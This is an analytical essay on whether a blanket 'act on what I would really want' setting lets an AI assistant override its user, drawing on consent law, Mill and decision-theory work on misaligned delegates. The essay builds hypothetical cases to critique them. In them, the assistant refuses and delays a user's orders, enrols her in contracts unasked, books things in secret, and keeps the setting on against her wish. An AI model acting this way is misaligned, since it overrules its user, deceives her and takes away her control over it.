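This account is kinder to Dana's setting than the disclosure picture, because it doesn't require her to foresee the coat or the course. But she does have to waive something in particular, and each of the assistant's four acts would breach a different norm without her agreement:

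- An agent shouldn't sign people up to contracts they haven't asked for, as the assistant did with the dental plan.
- It should carry out instructions promptly, which the assistant didn't do when it held her purchase.
- If it accepts a job, it should do as the person asks, which the assistant didn't do when it refused her order.
- It shouldn't deceive the person it works for, as the assistant did with the silent booking.

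The setting "Act on what I would really want" mentions none of these norms. A user could switch it on and mean only that the assistant should use some common sense.

People don't consent to everything that follows from what they agreed to. A patient who asks her doctor to do whatever it takes to stop her headaches hasn't agreed to brain surgery, even if that is what it takes. The doctor still has to ask her about the surgery. A defender might argue that all four acts follow from the wording, since an assistant that does what Dana would really want must sometimes delay or refuse, but that wouldn't show that Dana consented to them.

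Patients may also decline information. In *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), a leading case on informed consent, the California Supreme Court held that a doctor need not disclose risks to a patient who asks not to hear them. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine likewise protects people's wish not to know about their own health. So choosing not to be informed doesn't invalidate a person's consent.

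This precedent helps Dana's defender less than it seems to, because the man gave up only some information and kept the decision itself. He knows that the surgeon will replace his hip, that the operation carries risks, and that he can hear about them if he asks. If he woke up to find that the surgeon had also removed his gallbladder, on the ground that he would have wanted this on reflection, his refusal to hear about hip operations would not excuse the surgeon. And if he shouts "stop" before the anaesthetic takes effect, the surgeon has to stop.

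### Ignorance as the reason for delegating

A better reply from defenders of delegation is that requiring the user to be informed defeats the purpose of delegating. Dana lets the assistant choose her dental plan because she doesn't understand the options. If she first has to learn enough to judge the assistant's choice, she might as well choose a plan herself.

This is right about dental plans, because not knowing which plan is best is a good reason for her to let someone else pick one. But she also doesn't know what the assistant will do with her permission, and not knowing that it may refuse her orders is no reason to let it refuse them.

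A more reasonable standard is that Dana must understand the delegate and how it works, but not each decision it makes. The best defence of this standard comes from research on biobanks, which store tissue samples and health data for researchers to use over many years. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, argue that people should hear about the risks that are serious and likely enough to matter. In a clinical trial, these risks are mostly physical and differ between studies, so it makes sense to ask for consent to each study. Once a sample is stored, the physical risks are minimal. The remaining risks are that someone leaks the donor's data or uses the sample for research that offends the donor's values, and these depend more on how the biobank is run than on any single study. Donors should therefore judge the biobank's policies. Asking them about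 every study, perhaps hundreds of times a year, would tire them or make their consent routine.

To meet the same standard, Dana would need to know:

- what the assistant reads about her;
- how it decides that she is making a mistake;
- whether it may advise, delay, refuse or replace, and whether it will tell her;
- how often it is wrong when it does each of these things;
- who pays for it, and whether they profit from what she buys.

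She could learn some of this in five minutes. She would find it much harder to learn how the assistant decides that she is making a mistake, because even its developers can't fully trace how a language model reaches a particular estimate.

The error rate is also hard to convey, because an overall figure can mislead. Suppose that the assistant handles 1,000 matters for Dana, of which 950 are routine and 50 are cases where it overrides her request. It gets 931 of the routine ones right, or 98%, but only 20 of the overrides, or 40%. The company can truthfully advertise that the assistant is right 95% of the time, even though Dana would have done better to get her own way in three out of five overrides. Such a gap is plausible because the assistant overrides her only when its estimate conflicts with her request, and in those cases its estimate is most open to doubt. She needs the figure for overrides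 alone, which is difficult to measure because nobody can observe what a more reflective Dana would have wanted.

Her knowledge can also go out of date. An accountant's judgment doesn't normally change overnight, but the company may replace the model behind the assistant without renaming the setting, and the new model may be quicker to refuse.

A company can test whether users understand a permission. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, describes a company that tests its consent request on panels of customers until they find it understandable. Dana's company could describe the four acts to new users and ask which ones they think the setting allows. If the silent booking surprised most of them, the company couldn't claim that people who switched on the setting had agreed to such bookings. This test would be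 more informative than a tick box, especially since people often misjudge what assistants will do.

### How other fields limit open-ended consent

A person can fully understand that a permission has no limits, so giving them more information doesn't settle whether it is too open-ended. Medical researchers, privacy regulators, lawyers and legislators have all had to decide how much people can agree to in advance.

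#### Biobanks

A table from the NIH, the main American funder of medical research, distinguishes blanket consent, which covers future research "with no limitations", from broad consent, which has specified limitations. Not everyone uses the terms this way. *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent*, a report on an American survey, notes that some writers use "broad consent" for both, and its own version of blanket consent included committee review.

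*Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* calls blanket consent a "carte blanche" and the weakest protection among the models it compares. Such consent may be voluntary, but it isn't informed. Donors keep the right to withdraw, which is useful only if they know what researchers are doing. In *Broad consent for research with biological samples*, Christine Grady and colleagues (2015) proposed a compromise in which donors give broad consent at the start, others oversee the later research, and donors receive information during it where feasible.

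American federal rules now allow broad consent if researchers first give people the information required by the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). The description of the research must be full enough that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit the studies that follow. Researchers must say which data or samples they may use, whether others may receive them, and for how long, although the period can be indefinite. If people won't get details of each study, researchers must tell them so, and tell them that they might have refused some of the studies if asked. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), when researchers later want to use the material, a review board checks that the study falls within the scope of the consent.

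These rules protect donors' control over whether and how researchers use what they gave. Two parts would transfer well to an assistant. First, a setting like Dana's could come with the warning that the assistant will sometimes do things she would have refused if asked. Second, if someone declines to give broad consent, a review board can't later waive the consent requirement for that person's identifiable material. Similarly, if Dana declined to switch the setting on, the assistant shouldn't treat its estimate that she would agree on reflection as a reason to act as though the setting were on.

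But the comparison fails for overrides, the case the defender needs it to support. The federal rules allow broad consent only for storing and reusing data and samples. Researchers who want to give someone a drug still need informed consent to that study, unless a review board waives it under separate rules. A later study of a stored sample doesn't stop the donor from doing anything, whereas an override stops Dana from getting what she asked for. This difference also limits how far the defender can rely on Mikkelsen and colleagues. Their argument depends on each new use posing little risk of its own, but whether an override is harmful depends very much on the particular purchase or booking.

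#### European data protection

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires consent to be for a specific purpose, according to the European Commission's list of conditions. This is meant to prevent what the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) calls "function creep", in which a company gradually widens its use of people's data beyond what they agreed to. In one of the EDPB's examples, a cable company that has consent to use subscribers' viewing habits to suggest films needs new consent to let other companies use those habits to target advertising. The EDPB's guidelines also cite earlier advice that a purpose such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague to count as specific. Permission for an AI assistant to "act on what I would really want" is at least as vague.

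The rules are looser for scientific research. In draft guidelines, the EDPB (2026) accepts consent to an area such as cancer research, but not to "scientific research" in general, and it expects extra safeguards to compensate for the lack of detail. Before each new project, researchers should consider whether it matches people's reasonable expectations, and ask for consent again if it doesn't. In the draft's example, patients have consented to a group of hospitals using their treatment data in several named medical disciplines. An ethics committee reviews every project, and after five years the hospitals have to ask for permission before adding new data. The EDPB's factsheet on the draft, *Scientific research* (2026), describes the alternative, "dynamic consent", as asking people again as new projects or stages arise.

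The GDPR regulates the use of personal data, not purchases, and consent is only one of several grounds on which a company may use data. So these rules don't settle whether the assistant may refuse Dana's coat order. They bear more directly on the estimate behind the refusal. Dana may have agreed to let the assistant read her email to find a flight confirmation without considering that it might also read it for a quite different purpose, such as working out whether she tends to give up hobbies.

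Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, says one risk of AI agents is that companies may set purposes too broadly in order to allow for open-ended tasks. It has also warned, as Inside Privacy reports, that explicit consent may be hard to rely on, because an agent may come across or infer sensitive information, such as health details, that nobody expected it to handle. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has been in talks about AI agents with several global technology companies, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026).

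#### Lawyers' conflicts of interest

American law firms sometimes ask new clients to agree in advance that the firm may later represent someone whose interests conflict with theirs. The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.7 Conflict of Interest Current Clients* (2023), a model that states adapt for their own use, allows a lawyer to go ahead despite a conflict if all of these conditions hold:

- the lawyer reasonably believes that she can represent each affected client competently and diligently;
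- the law doesn't prohibit it;
- she wouldn't be representing one client in a claim against another in the same proceeding;
- each affected client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.

Only the last condition is about consent, so there are some conflicts that a client can't cure by agreeing to them.

Under Comment 22 on the rule, in the version published by Washington Courts, a client's waiver of future conflicts is generally effective to the extent that the client reasonably understands its material risks. A client who is already familiar with a particular type of conflict can ordinarily waive it. A waiver that is "general and open ended" is ordinarily ineffective, because the client probably won't have understood the risks. A waiver is more likely to be effective if the client is an experienced user of legal services who knows that a conflict may arise, particularly if a separate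 lawyer advises the client and the waiver covers only unrelated matters. The bar association took a stricter position in a 1993 opinion but withdrew it as inconsistent with the newer rules, as Spahn notes in a summary of the later opinion.

The rule protects a client's claim to loyalty from someone who knows much more than the client does. It applies well if the assistant's maker earns money from what Dana buys, since she would then be agreeing to divided loyalty without knowing who might benefit. It is less relevant to honest mistakes, because an entirely loyal assistant can still be wrong about pottery. The rule's leniency towards experienced clients suggests that a company could start users with a narrow permission and offer to widen it once they have seen how the assistant behaves. After Dana has seen the assistant hold twenty purchases, she knows far more about what she is permitting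 than she did on the first day.

#### Powers of attorney

The power of attorney is the most helpful precedent for Dana's defender. It is a document in which one person, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to act for her in legal and financial matters. Many American states let a principal give an agent general authority over her property and finances in a single sentence, and the statute specifies what that authority includes.

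Even so, general words don't transfer every power. Under the Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024), an agent needs express authority in the document to make a gift, create or revoke a trust, change who will receive money under a beneficiary designation, or pass his authority to somebody else. With powers like these, an agent could give away the principal's savings or undo her plans for who inherits them.

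This comparison carries over better than the others because the agent does much the same work as Dana's assistant, entering into contracts and spending money in her name. The comparison supports the dental plan, provided that insurance is among the matters she handed over. It also suggests that general words never permit the assistant to do certain things, such as give away her money, share her private messages or hand her affairs to another agent. Acting against her present instruction surely belongs on that list too.

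A power of attorney also gives the agent authority without taking any away from the principal. A woman who has signed one can still sell her own car, and her agent can't block the sale even if he thinks she will regret it. The defender can therefore cite a power of attorney as a good precedent for gap-filling, but not for overrides.

The other three fields also let people change their minds. Donors can withdraw from research. Clients can revoke a waiver and dismiss their lawyer, though the lawyer can sometimes keep acting for the other client. Under the GDPR's *CHAPTER II Principles*, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, although withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses of the data unlawful. None of these fields lets anyone use an open-ended permission to overrule the competent person who gave it.

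### Whether some decisions can be handed over at all

The problems so far could be reduced by explaining Dana's permission better or making it narrower. The remaining objection is that some things aren't hers to give, however clearly she understands and describes them. Sunstein makes exceptions for slavery and a few intimate decisions, but the main argument for this objection comes from Mill.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which a person sells himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom can't require that he be "free not to be free". We normally leave people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty. But a man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose.

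Mill also argued in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that people are usually the best judges of their own interests when they judge from experience, particularly present experience. This presumption fails when someone decides in advance what will be good for him at some distant time and can't reverse the decision even after experience has shown it to be a mistake. Dana's case is closer to this one than to slavery, because she switched on her setting before she had seen a single override. The argument shows why she must be able to take the permission back, though not that she was wrong to delegate.

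Mill's argument from freedom is open to dispute. A soldier who volunteers for a mission he won't survive also gives up all his future choices, and many people admire him for it. If liberty includes deciding what one's life is for, it isn't obvious why it should always exclude decisions that reduce one's future liberty. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. Feinberg thought people would be within their rights to do so if the decision were fully voluntary, but that the state could still refuse to enforce such contracts because it is so hard to be sure that anyone made one voluntarily.

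Others think that a person can't give away his judgment. A man who promises to obey an officer still has to decide whether to carry out each order. Robert Paul Wolff, a philosophical anarchist, argued that people are responsible for what they do because they can choose, and that they can't give up this responsibility, though they may refuse to acknowledge it. On this view, Dana can delegate the choice of a dental plan, but she remains responsible for delegating it.

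Mühlhoff (2026) applies a related idea to language models in *New open-access article*, a summary of his paper "From delegation to moral abdication". He classifies uses of these models by how much judgment the user delegates and how much "epistemic control" the user keeps, which roughly means the ability to know and check what the result is based on. Uses that look alike on the screen can differ greatly in both respects. Suppose one teacher reads an essay and asks a model to comment on the grade she has in mind, while another pastes in thirty essays she hasn't read and copies out the grades. Only the first can explain a grade to a pupil who disputes it.

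Mühlhoff argues that people should use language models only as tools, and that users must keep control of the underlying knowledge, judge independently, and be able to justify their decisions and take responsibility for them. When they can't, he argues, delegation is in danger of becoming moral abdication. His two case studies are automated grading in schools and the termination of contracts in public administration.

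By this standard, Dana's setting looks bad because it delegates a great deal of judgment and leaves her with little control, particularly if the assistant doesn't tell her what it has done. Even the dental plan is doubtful, since she may have no idea why she is on it. But in Mühlhoff's case studies, people use a model to make decisions about other people, who are entitled to reasons. Dana owes nobody a justification for her dental plan. The charge of abdication becomes serious when her assistant's decisions affect others. If it cancels her dinner with a friend who has just lost his job, he can reasonably ask her why, and it would be a poor answer to say that her assistant estimated she would want to.

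Dana's permission also escapes much of Mill's objection because she can withdraw it by switching off the setting, whereas the slave loses his freedom for good. But this defence works only if switching off the setting ends the assistant's authority. Read literally, "act on what I would really want" applies to that decision as well. If she tells the assistant to turn the setting off and it leaves it on because it estimates that, on reflection, she would want to keep it, she can no longer get her decisions back by asking. A permission is therefore revocable only if it doesn't let the assistant judge whether the user really wants to cancel it.

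Revocability also makes it harder to use the setting to justify overrides. If Dana can withdraw the whole permission, she can presumably withdraw it for one coat. If she can't, the permission binds her later self, and anyone defending the override still has to answer Mill's objection.

### What a blanket permission could cover

Under the strictest standard these fields suggest, a permission covers an act only if it expressly identified that kind of act and its purpose, and the person understood the likely consequences. A blanket permission identifies no kind of act, so it covers none of Dana's four cases. The standard seems too strict for the dental plan, at least if she can easily change it. She would have to name every kind of errand in advance, which would remove most of the benefit of delegating.

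The most lenient standard that still takes Mill's objection seriously requires only that Dana agreed voluntarily, that her words can reasonably include the act, and that she can withdraw her permission at any time.

| Act | Strictest standard | Most lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
| Dental plan | No, because she never mentioned insurance | Yes, if the assistant tells her and she can change it |
| Held purchase | No, because she never agreed to delays | Yes, until she tells it to go ahead |
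| Refused order | No, because she never agreed to refusals | Only as a first response, which she can overrule |
| Silent booking | No, because she never agreed to deception | No, because she can't withdraw from something she doesn't know about |

The lenient standard therefore permits the assistant to act on its own judgment at first in three of the cases, but never to overrule a user who then insists. Dana's general permission may excuse the assistant's first refusal of the pottery course, but not a second refusal after she has insisted.

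The silent booking fails both standards, although people can agree to some deception in advance. Psychologists sometimes tell volunteers that a study will mislead them about something, without saying what, and ask whether they still want to take part. Dana could likewise tell her assistant to plan a surprise weekend for her and to lie about where she is going. But she would have to ask for that, and switching on a setting described as doing what she would really want does not amount to asking to be deceived.

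## When handing over every decision is rational

Lawyers and research ethicists distrust blanket permissions because the person who gives one can't foresee what it will cover. Decision theorists have become similarly wary by asking when a rational person would prefer an agent's choices to her own on every problem that might arise. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls this "universal delegation" and shows that it is rational only under very strict conditions. Dana's setting comes close to it, since "act on what I would really want" excludes no decisions.

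### Beliefs, values and reach

In the model, a principal needs a decision made, and an agent could make it for her. A decision problem is a set of options, each with a numerical value for every way the world might turn out. The principal can choose the option that looks best by her own probabilities, or let the agent choose. She has to consider how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and which acts and problems are open to it. She may be unsure about all three.

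Delegating to a better-informed agent can be a mistake if the agent has different values. In one of the paper's examples, Alice may open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides for herself, she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob learns one amount that the box doesn't hold before he decides. If he shared Alice's values, letting him decide would raise her average to about 2.33. But Bob values every payoff at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens the box when she would want it shut, and sometimes leaves it shut when she would want it open. This lowers her average by 0.42, to about 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

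The model assumes that both parties are ideal reasoners who maximise expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues accept that people and neural networks often don't reason this way, but argue that this makes the problem harder. If it is difficult to justify delegating every decision to a rational agent whose workings are clear, it will be more difficult with an opaque one.

### Total trust

Suppose for now that the agent shares the principal's values and differs only in its beliefs. The principal "totally trusts" the agent if, for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

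E[*X* | the agent expects *X* to be at least *t*] ≥ *t*

where E is the principal's own expectation. *X* can be anything with a numerical value, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the benefit of a dental plan. Whenever she learns that the agent has a high estimate of *X*, she must come to have a high estimate too.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) proved in *Deference Done Better* that a principal totally trusts an agent if and only if she "values" the agent, meaning that for any decision, she expects to do at least as well by letting the agent choose. They compare this to wanting to give someone power of attorney.

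An invented example shows why handing over every decision is rational only with total trust. Dana has won a prize and can take either a holiday or $800 in cash. The assistant will estimate that the holiday is worth either $900 or $500 to her. She doesn't totally trust it, and if she heard the $900 estimate, she would value the holiday at only $700. If she delegates, the assistant takes the holiday whenever its estimate is $900, which by her own valuation gives her $700 instead of $800. When its estimate is $500, it takes the cash, which she could have done herself. So she does better by always taking the cash.

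Total trust is also sufficient, at least when there are two options. Suppose the assistant picks one option where Dana would have picked the other. It must expect its choice to turn out at least as well as hers. If she totally trusts it, she would expect the same on learning this, so she can't expect the change to leave her worse off.

Total trust is demanding because it covers every quantity. Dana might totally trust the assistant about insurance premiums and flight delays, but she would also have to trust it about how much she will enjoy pottery and whether she still loves her fiancé.

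### When the agent's values may differ

Herrmann and colleagues then let the agent's values differ from the principal's. They assume that the agent knows its own beliefs and values, and that the principal may face a wide enough range of problems. Under these assumptions, she should be willing to hand over every problem if and only if the following holds for any acts *a* and *b* and for any beliefs and values the agent might turn out to have:

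if E[*u*(*a*) | the agent's beliefs and values] > E[*u*(*b*) | the agent's beliefs and values], then the agent expects *v*(*a*) > *v*(*b*)

Here *u* is the principal's utility and *v* is the agent's. If the principal would prefer *a* to *b* after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must also prefer *a* to *b*. And whenever the agent thinks one event more likely than another, she must come to think it at least as likely as the other.

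Universal delegation requires Dana to do at least as well by delegating as by choosing for herself on every problem, so a single problem where she expects to do worse rules it out. The proof constructs such a problem from one possible disagreement. Suppose the assistant might value saving a little more than Dana does, and would then refuse her a $30 concert ticket that is worth $40 to her. Consider a choice between two options that have the same result unless the assistant has those values, in which case one buys the ticket and the other doesn't. If she delegates this choice, she loses $10 when the assistant has those values and gains nothing when it doesn't. Even if she thinks there is only a 1% chance that it has them, she expects to lose 10 cents by delegating.

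Some disagreement is likely in practice. According to Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, companies train their models towards values that the companies choose, and customers can't undo this with better instructions. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after this training, and found that the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave legitimate reasons to. The study was about business decisions, but Dana's assistant also has priorities that its maker set.

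### The rain bet

A principal who delegates only one kind of decision can tolerate a lot of disagreement with the agent. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, somebody will offer the principal a bet on rain, in effect a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The agent, who shares her values, will put it at either 60% or 40%. She thinks the agent is far too cautious, so an estimate of 60% would make her certain of rain, and an estimate of 40% would make her certain of a dry day.

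| Price of ticket | Agent at 60% | Agent at 40% | Average gain if the agent decides | If she decides alone | If she hears its forecast, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30¢ | Buys | Buys | 20¢ | 20¢ | 35¢ |
| 50¢ | Buys | Doesn't buy | 25¢ | 0¢ | 25¢ |
| 90¢ | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | 0¢ | 0¢ | 5¢ |

Whatever the ticket's price, she expects to do at least as well by letting the agent decide as by deciding alone, and better when the price is close to 50 cents. But they can still disagree about whether to buy. If the ticket costs 90 cents and the agent puts the chance of rain at 60%, she is certain it will rain and would want to buy, but the agent won't.

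This disagreement costs her nothing as long as she delegates only bets on rain. But universal delegation also includes bets whose terms depend on the agent's forecast. Suppose a seller offers the 90-cent ticket and promises to refund it unless the agent's forecast is 60%. If she decides alone, she buys it. Half the time she gets her money back, and the other half it rains and she makes 10 cents, so she gains 5 cents on average. If the agent decides, it turns the ticket down when its forecast is 60%, which is the only case where the ticket isn't refunded, so she gains nothing. She should therefore keep this decision for herself.

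Dana faces some decisions that resemble a ticket whose value depends on the agent's own opinion. Whether she should keep the assistant, narrow its permission or switch to a rival depends on what the assistant believes and values. She has good reason to make those decisions herself, even if she delegates nearly everything else.

Dorst and colleagues point out that most deference in real life is limited in this way. People trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. *Local Trust*, which explains their work in plainer language, adds that the best policy is often to hear the expert's opinion and then decide. In its example, a person who learns that a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 75% would put it at 70% herself. She would rather bet on the forecaster's probabilities than on her original ones, but she would do better still by combining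 the two.

The last column of the table shows the same advantage, which is relevant to the overrides. Hearing the assistant's reasoning about the dental plan might not be worth Dana's time. But when she has just asked for a coat, she is already thinking about coats, and the assistant can tell her its doubts in a sentence. If she takes proper account of them, she should do at least as well as she would by letting it decide, though she may not be able to do so at one in the morning.

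### Delegating on average

These theorems don't show that a blanket permission is always irrational. Dana may reasonably accept some bad decisions if she expects the assistant to do better overall on the problems she is likely to face, even if it wouldn't do better on every conceivable problem. Herrmann and colleagues make the same point.

In the earlier example of 1,000 matters, the assistant was wrong in 30 of the 50 cases where it overrode Dana. Suppose that year is typical and the assistant saves her an average of $2 in time and trouble on each of the 950 routine matters. Suppose also that she gains $30 from each correct override and loses $30 from each mistaken one. The arrangement is then worth $1,600 a year to her, so blanket permission is much better than none. But it would be worth $1,900 if she excluded the overrides.

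A blanket permission is therefore best only if the principal can't identify a kind of decision she expects to make better herself, or if excluding those decisions would be more trouble than it's worth. Dana could exclude overrides in one sentence, but she would find it harder to exclude, say, every purchase that depends on a taste she hasn't yet developed.

Limits also protect a user who has misjudged the assistant's aims. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a medical planner who doesn't know whether an AI is trying to help or to do harm. The planner knows that 25% of patients need a treatment but not which ones. If the AI receives only information that separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, it can cause mistaken treatment of at most 1% of patients. Letting it influence more patients increases both the good and the harm it might do. A planner who is optimistic enough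 about the AI would still give it full influence, so the argument for limits depends on how much weight the worst case deserves.

### How reach changes the calculation

An agent may also be worth using because it can do things the principal can't. Herrmann and colleagues imagine another Alice and Bob, who have the same beliefs and values and open a box whenever its average payoff isn't negative. Alice has access to three boxes. One averages 2, one averages 0, and she leaves the third shut because it averages a loss. Bob has access to the same three and two more, which average 2.5 and 5 and contain no losses. If each of them is equally likely to face any box available to them, Alice gets about 0.67 on average and Bob gets 1.90.

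Alice should let Bob act for her even if he charges a fee of 1. She should do so even if he is trying to minimize her payoff, provided that his worst option is better for her than her own best option. But Bob's reach can also make delegation much worse, since he might have access to terrible boxes that Alice could never have opened.

Dana changes what her assistant can do whenever she connects an account. A poor estimate of what she wants will mostly waste her time while the assistant can only read prices and draft messages, but it could end a friendship once the assistant can send email. A permission that was sensible when she gave it may therefore become reckless after she connects more accounts, even though the assistant's beliefs and values have not changed.

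Dana can also learn from experience which decisions to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in which a principal tries both delegating and deciding alone, and gradually settles on whichever works better. They warn that this is less useful as the stakes rise. Dana can find out by trial and error whether to delegate her choice of lunch, but mistakes in choosing a mortgage would harm her too much for her to learn that way.

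### Expecting the assistant to choose as you would

So far, the question has been what Dana should do given her beliefs about the assistant. If those beliefs are wrong, she can reason perfectly and still end up worse off than without an assistant. The economists He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) model how this happens in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*.

In the model, the best action for a person is ω + θ, where ω describes the situation and θ describes how the person's tastes differ from the average. Suppose friends often ask Dana to sponsor them for charity. Then ω is how much more or less than usual a particular cause deserves, and θ is how generous she is compared with other people. Her loss is the square of the difference between her ideal gift and the gift actually made.

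She doesn't know ω unless she spends time looking into the cause. She can do that, or she can give her usual amount without looking, or she can delegate. An AI acting for her gives ω + *b*, where *b* is its bias compared with the average person. It ignores θ. But Dana expects it to give ω + *rb* + ρθ, where *r* and ρ are numbers between 0 and 1:

- *r* is the share of the AI's bias that she anticipates. At 1 she anticipates all of it, and at 0 she expects the AI to choose as the average person would. The paper calls this mistake "anthropomorphic projection", and it is worse when *r* is lower.
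- ρ is how far she expects the AI to share her own tastes. At 0 she doesn't expect this at all, and at 1 she expects it to choose exactly as she would. This mistake is "self-projection", and it is worse when ρ is higher.

When *b* is the same in every situation, the loss she expects from delegating is (*rb* − (1 − ρ)θ)², while her true loss is (*b* − θ)². Suppose that the AI is too generous, with *b* = 2, that Dana is less generous than average, with θ = −1, and that *r* and ρ are both 0.5. The variance of ω is 4, and looking into each cause would take too long to be worthwhile. Then:

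- the loss she expects from delegating is (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25;
- her expected loss from deciding alone is 4, because she gives her usual amount and takes no account of the cause;
- her true loss from delegating is (2 + 1)² = 9.

She delegates because she expects the AI's squared error to be 2.25, which is less than the 4 she would expect if she decided herself. The AI's squared error is actually 9, so delegating leaves her worse off. If each unit is $10, she expects the AI to give $15 too much, but it will give $30 too much. If she had decided herself and ignored the differences between causes, she would typically have been wrong by about $20.

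A less biased AI can leave the user worse off. Take a user with average tastes, so that θ = 0, and keep *r* at 0.5. If the AI's bias is 4.1, she expects a loss of about 4.2 from delegating, so she decides alone and loses 4. If the developer reduces the bias to 3.9, she expects a loss of about 3.8 and delegates, but her true loss is about 15.2. She now trusts the AI enough to use it, though it is still too biased to be worth using. Self-projection can have a similar effect. People with very unusual tastes may do better than people with moderately unusual tastes because they are less tempted to delegate.

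### How large the mistakes are

In January 2025, He and colleagues tested for both mistakes with 300 people in the United States, recruited online. Participants first made their own choices on nine problems for tokens worth real money. They decided how much to gamble, how large a payment would have to be for them to wait an extra month for it, and how much to give to a stranger, and they played two games of strategy. They then predicted the average choice that an AI chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, would make on behalf of a busy user, and earned a bonus for each close prediction.

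On one problem, participants could give a stranger any part of 100 tokens. They gave 27 on average and predicted that the AI would give 32, but GPT-4o gave 49. Their prediction was only about a fifth of the way from the human average to the AI's choice, so the estimate of *r* is 0.20, the highest of the nine estimates. The lowest was 0.08. The measure may slightly overstate the participants' accuracy, because it doesn't account for direction. On one gambling problem, people staked 32 tokens and predicted that the AI would stake 36, but it staked 12.

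The estimates of ρ ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. A participant who gave 10 tokens more than average on a giving problem predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 tokens more on that problem than other participants predicted, although all of them were predicting the same number. More generous participants also expected more generosity from the AI on a giving problem they hadn't faced themselves, so they weren't simply repeating their earlier answers. People who used AI often showed about as much self-projection as people who didn't.

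The estimates of *r* may not hold for current systems, because they come from GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI (2026) announced it would remove from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. He and colleagues accept that newer models may behave more as people expect, but they think self-projection is more likely to last, because it doesn't depend on how good the AI is. If people with different tastes each expect the same system to share their tastes, most of them must be at least partly wrong.

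Unlike GPT-4o in the experiment, Dana's assistant adapts to her. The model allows for this by letting θ stand for what the assistant has not learned about her. Self-projection would then lead her to overestimate how much it has learned.

The participants only predicted what an AI would do and never delegated anything to it, so the experiment doesn't show that these mistakes lead to bad delegation. Other experiments support that link. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people chose between an AI agent that had learned from their past choices and one that followed their written instructions. Most (82%) picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants were also more likely to delegate to an AI when they believed it was more accurate.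 On one measure, they revised those beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence warranted. Dana may therefore learn from her assistant's mistakes more slowly than the ideal principal in the simulations.

### Unwise consent and invalid consent

These models are only about whether delegating is wise, and people often validly agree to unwise things. A man who overpays for a car that the seller described honestly still owns the car and owes the money. If Dana's setting leaves her worse off than deciding for herself, she may have made a poor choice, but it doesn't follow that the assistant lacked permission. And even if delegating would be wise because the assistant satisfies both theorems, it still needs Dana's permission before spending her money.

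The evidence bears on validity only if valid consent requires understanding the delegate, as the comparison with biobanks suggested. By that standard, self-projection is a particular problem for overrides. If Dana assumes that any sensible assistant would agree with her, she will read "act on what I would really want" as a promise to do more of what she already wants. She could know that the setting allows overrides and still expect almost none.

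But valid consent can't require Dana to predict the assistant perfectly. In September 2025, He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict other participants' choices instead of an AI's, and found about as much self-projection. If self-projection alone made consent invalid, nobody could validly authorise a lawyer or an accountant either. A more reasonable test is whether the misunderstanding was large enough to change her decision to delegate. In the charity example it was, because Dana would have decided alone if she had known what the AI would give.

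A company that tests whether new users understand the setting could also ask them to predict what the assistant would do in a dozen cases, then show them its real choices before they switch the setting on. It should do this before users start correcting the assistant. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped refine an AI agent meant to represent their opinions. Most of them saw it give good answers by the end, and they tended to agree strongly that it represented them well. One participant felt this way even though the agent matched that person's stated opinions poorly in a separate check, whose results the participants never saw.

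## What people delegate, and how it turns out

The consent reply depends on people wanting to delegate and standing by that choice afterwards. Dana might gladly let an assistant book her flights, be furious when it refuses to book one, and be grateful a week later. Researchers therefore have to ask separately whether people will hand over tasks, whether they will accept being overridden, and whether they approve once they see the result. Most of the evidence is about the first question.

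### Early surveys on shopping

Sunstein's 2014 article on choosing not to choose included surveys about "predictive shopping", in which a seller works out what people want, sends it to them and charges them for it. In a national sample, 41% said they would enrol in such a programme for books. Only 29% approved of a seller enrolling people without their consent.

A defender of consent would expect that gap, but it was reversed for household goods, where 38% approved of a system that bought things nobody had requested and 32% said they would enrol in one. Sunstein wrote that support rose when people explicitly chose to take part, which fits the figures for books but not for household goods. The questions may measure different attitudes, since people can approve of a service they don't want to use. In both cases, most people said they wouldn't enrol.

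### What people will pay to decide for themselves

People may turn down a delegate because they expect it to choose badly, or because they like deciding. To separate these motives, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, had people choose whether to keep a decision or delegate it, then asked them to value lotteries with the same payoffs but no decision attached. Someone who cares only about payoffs should value the two equally, but a large majority valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) repeated the experiment and got very similar results for individuals. Teams, on the whole, valued control about as much as individuals did.

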